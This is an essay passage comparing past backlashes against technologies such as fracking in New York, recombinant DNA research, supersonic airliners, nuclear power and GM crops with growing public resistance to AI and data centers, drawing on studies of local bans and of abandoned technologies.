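*Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) found that 164 of New York's 994 towns and cities passed their own bans or temporary halts between March 2010 and July 2013, during the state review. Of the 65 towns within ten miles of a proposed well, three did so (5 percent, compared with 16 percent of all towns). Towns about 40 miles from a proposed well were the most likely to pass a restriction.

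Campaigns to ban fracking were just as likely to start near the wells as in towns up to 40 miles away, but the ones near the wells usually lost. Gas companies pay landowners for the right to drill and give them a share of the income, and many owners had formed groups to negotiate better terms. In counties with such a group, towns were about half as likely to pass a restriction, after Dokshin accounted for other differences. In one town he studied closely, 21 of the 95 residents who spoke at hearings favored fracking. The median supporter owned 87 acres, compared with less than 3 for the median opponent.

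People farther away could still worry about water and trucks but had no prospect of payment. Another study of the same towns, *No Fracking Way*, found that bans were most common where residents' water was most vulnerable to contamination and where companies had done little drilling.

By contrast, Miklian found that counties with a data center project on record were more likely than others to restrict data centers. One reason may be that a gas company pays many landowners across a district, while a data center developer buys a single site and pays most of the neighbors nothing. If so, regular payments to nearby households might weaken opposition more than promises of jobs do.

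Fracking also became partisan within a few years. In 2008, New York's legislature passed a law to make drilling easier, with overwhelming support from both parties. When the first towns acted in 2010, Democratic towns were no more likely than others to restrict fracking. By July 2013, a town where the Democratic vote was 12 points higher than in another was more than twice as likely to restrict it. Nine of the towns that acted had no gas-bearing shale beneath them. Dokshin attributes the change to national publicity, which gave Democrats a reason to oppose fracking wherever they lived. His data can't separate this from the other possibility, that Republican towns became less willing to restrict fracking.

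### Surveys of abandoned technologies

People have given up powerful technologies before, though those who think AI is unstoppable often say nobody ever has. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of risk and cost. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

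Such cases are easy to overlook because historians write much more about weapons that were built than about those that weren't. And when a government gives up a technology because of its dangers, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens. But his list can't show how often it happens, because that would also require counting the technologies that opponents tried and failed to stop.

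The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports on three: nuclear power, cooling the planet artificially, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that such trials could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of that value would have gone to the public, so the estimate doesn't show how tempted any drug company was. The group lists fracking and GM crops as plausible cases that it hasn't investigated.

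Two of this section's cases don't fit the definition well. The supersonic airliner would probably have lost money, so giving it up was less of a sacrifice than it seemed. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had a personal reason to do so, since they would have been among the first people infected if an experiment had gone wrong.

### How AI compares

The table covers six features that could make a technology easier or harder to stop.

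| Technology | Fixed sites | Substitute | Developers | Military rivalry | Daily users | Trigger event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and threshing machines | Workshops and farms | Hand labor | Many small makers | None | Workshop and farm workers | Pay cuts; poor harvest of 1830 |
| DNA research | Laboratories | Slower methods | A small number of laboratories | Little | None | Harvard's planned laboratory |
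| Supersonic airliners | Airports | Ordinary jets | One American builder | Mainly prestige and exports | None in 1971 | No single event |
| Fracking in New York | Wells | Gas from elsewhere | Many drilling companies | None | None directly | No single event |
| Nuclear power in the US | Reactors | Coal, then gas | A few builders, many utilities | Strong in weapons, weak in power plants | Electricity customers | Three Mile Island |
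| GM crops in the EU | Fields | Ordinary seed | A few large companies | None | Few knowing users | BSE and unlabeled soybeans |
| AI | Data centers | People and older software, for some tasks | A few at the frontier | Strong | Hundreds of millions | Hugging Face attack |

Like reactors and gas wells, data centers are large projects that neighbors can see and local officials can often refuse. But a data center developer that is refused can more easily build elsewhere, because a data center can serve users thousands of miles away. A utility needs a power plant connected to its own customers' grid, and a gas company can drill only where there is gas.

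Frontier model development is more like DNA research in 1974, because a small number of experts do the work and some of them have asked for limits. Cambridge residents took the biologists' pause as a sign of guilt, according to Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies. He told Cambridge Day that they thought, "Where there's smoke, there's fire," a reaction AI executives might recognize.

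DNA research is a poor comparison for AI because the funding and the evidence about risk differ. In 1974, most of the DNA laboratories depended on the same public funder, and few had investors waiting for a return. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and have no common funder to enforce limits on them. Biologists could also test whether altered bacteria survived outside a laboratory, and the results were reassuring. AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a future system will stay under control.

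Congress canceled the American supersonic airliner even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were all ahead, which shows that a country can hold back a technology despite foreign rivalry. But falling behind in supersonic airliners threatened American prestige and some aircraft sales, while many officials believe that falling behind in AI would make the country less safe. Private investors also pay for most AI development, so Congress can't stop it by cutting a budget.

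Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have more in common with the croppers. Most English workers in the 1810s couldn't vote and had few legal ways to resist, whereas today's workers can elect a different government. AI could also affect many occupations at once, which would give it far more opponents. Evidence from 1830 suggests workers' anger will depend partly on how easily they can find other work.

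The biggest difference between AI and the other cases is that hundreds of millions of people had already chosen to use chatbots by the time the backlash became strong. Shoppers gained nothing they could notice from GM soy, and no American had ever flown on a supersonic airliner when Congress canceled the project. A government that banned chatbots would be taking away something voters already use. This protects chatbots more than data centers, because heavy users of AI oppose local data centers almost as often as non-users do.

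Maas adds that restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that AI mostly did not meet these conditions. Public dislike has since grown, but AI now earns money at every stage of its development, which makes voluntary restraint less likely.

### Backlash without social media

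A strong backlash against a technology clearly doesn't require social media. The Luddites, the critics of DNA research and the opponents of the supersonic airliner didn't have it, and neither did the movements that first turned Americans against nuclear power and Europeans against GM crops.

Of the four cases, only New York's campaign against fracking, between 2010 and 2014, took place when activists could use Facebook and YouTube. *The Winning Strategies Behind New York's Fracking Ban*, by Food & Water Watch, one of the groups involved, describes printed reports, community meetings and the 2010 documentary *Gasland*. Dokshin tracked newspaper coverage and Google searches but not social media, so his study can't show how much social media contributed.

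Earlier movements also drew on distrust unrelated to the technology they opposed. Cambridge Day connects the suspicion of Harvard's scientists in 1976 to the Vietnam War, Watergate and the exposure of unethical medical experiments. BSE had a similar effect on British attitudes to GM food. Anger at social media companies may be adding to resistance to AI in the same way, but the earlier cases suggest that another scandal could have had the same effect.
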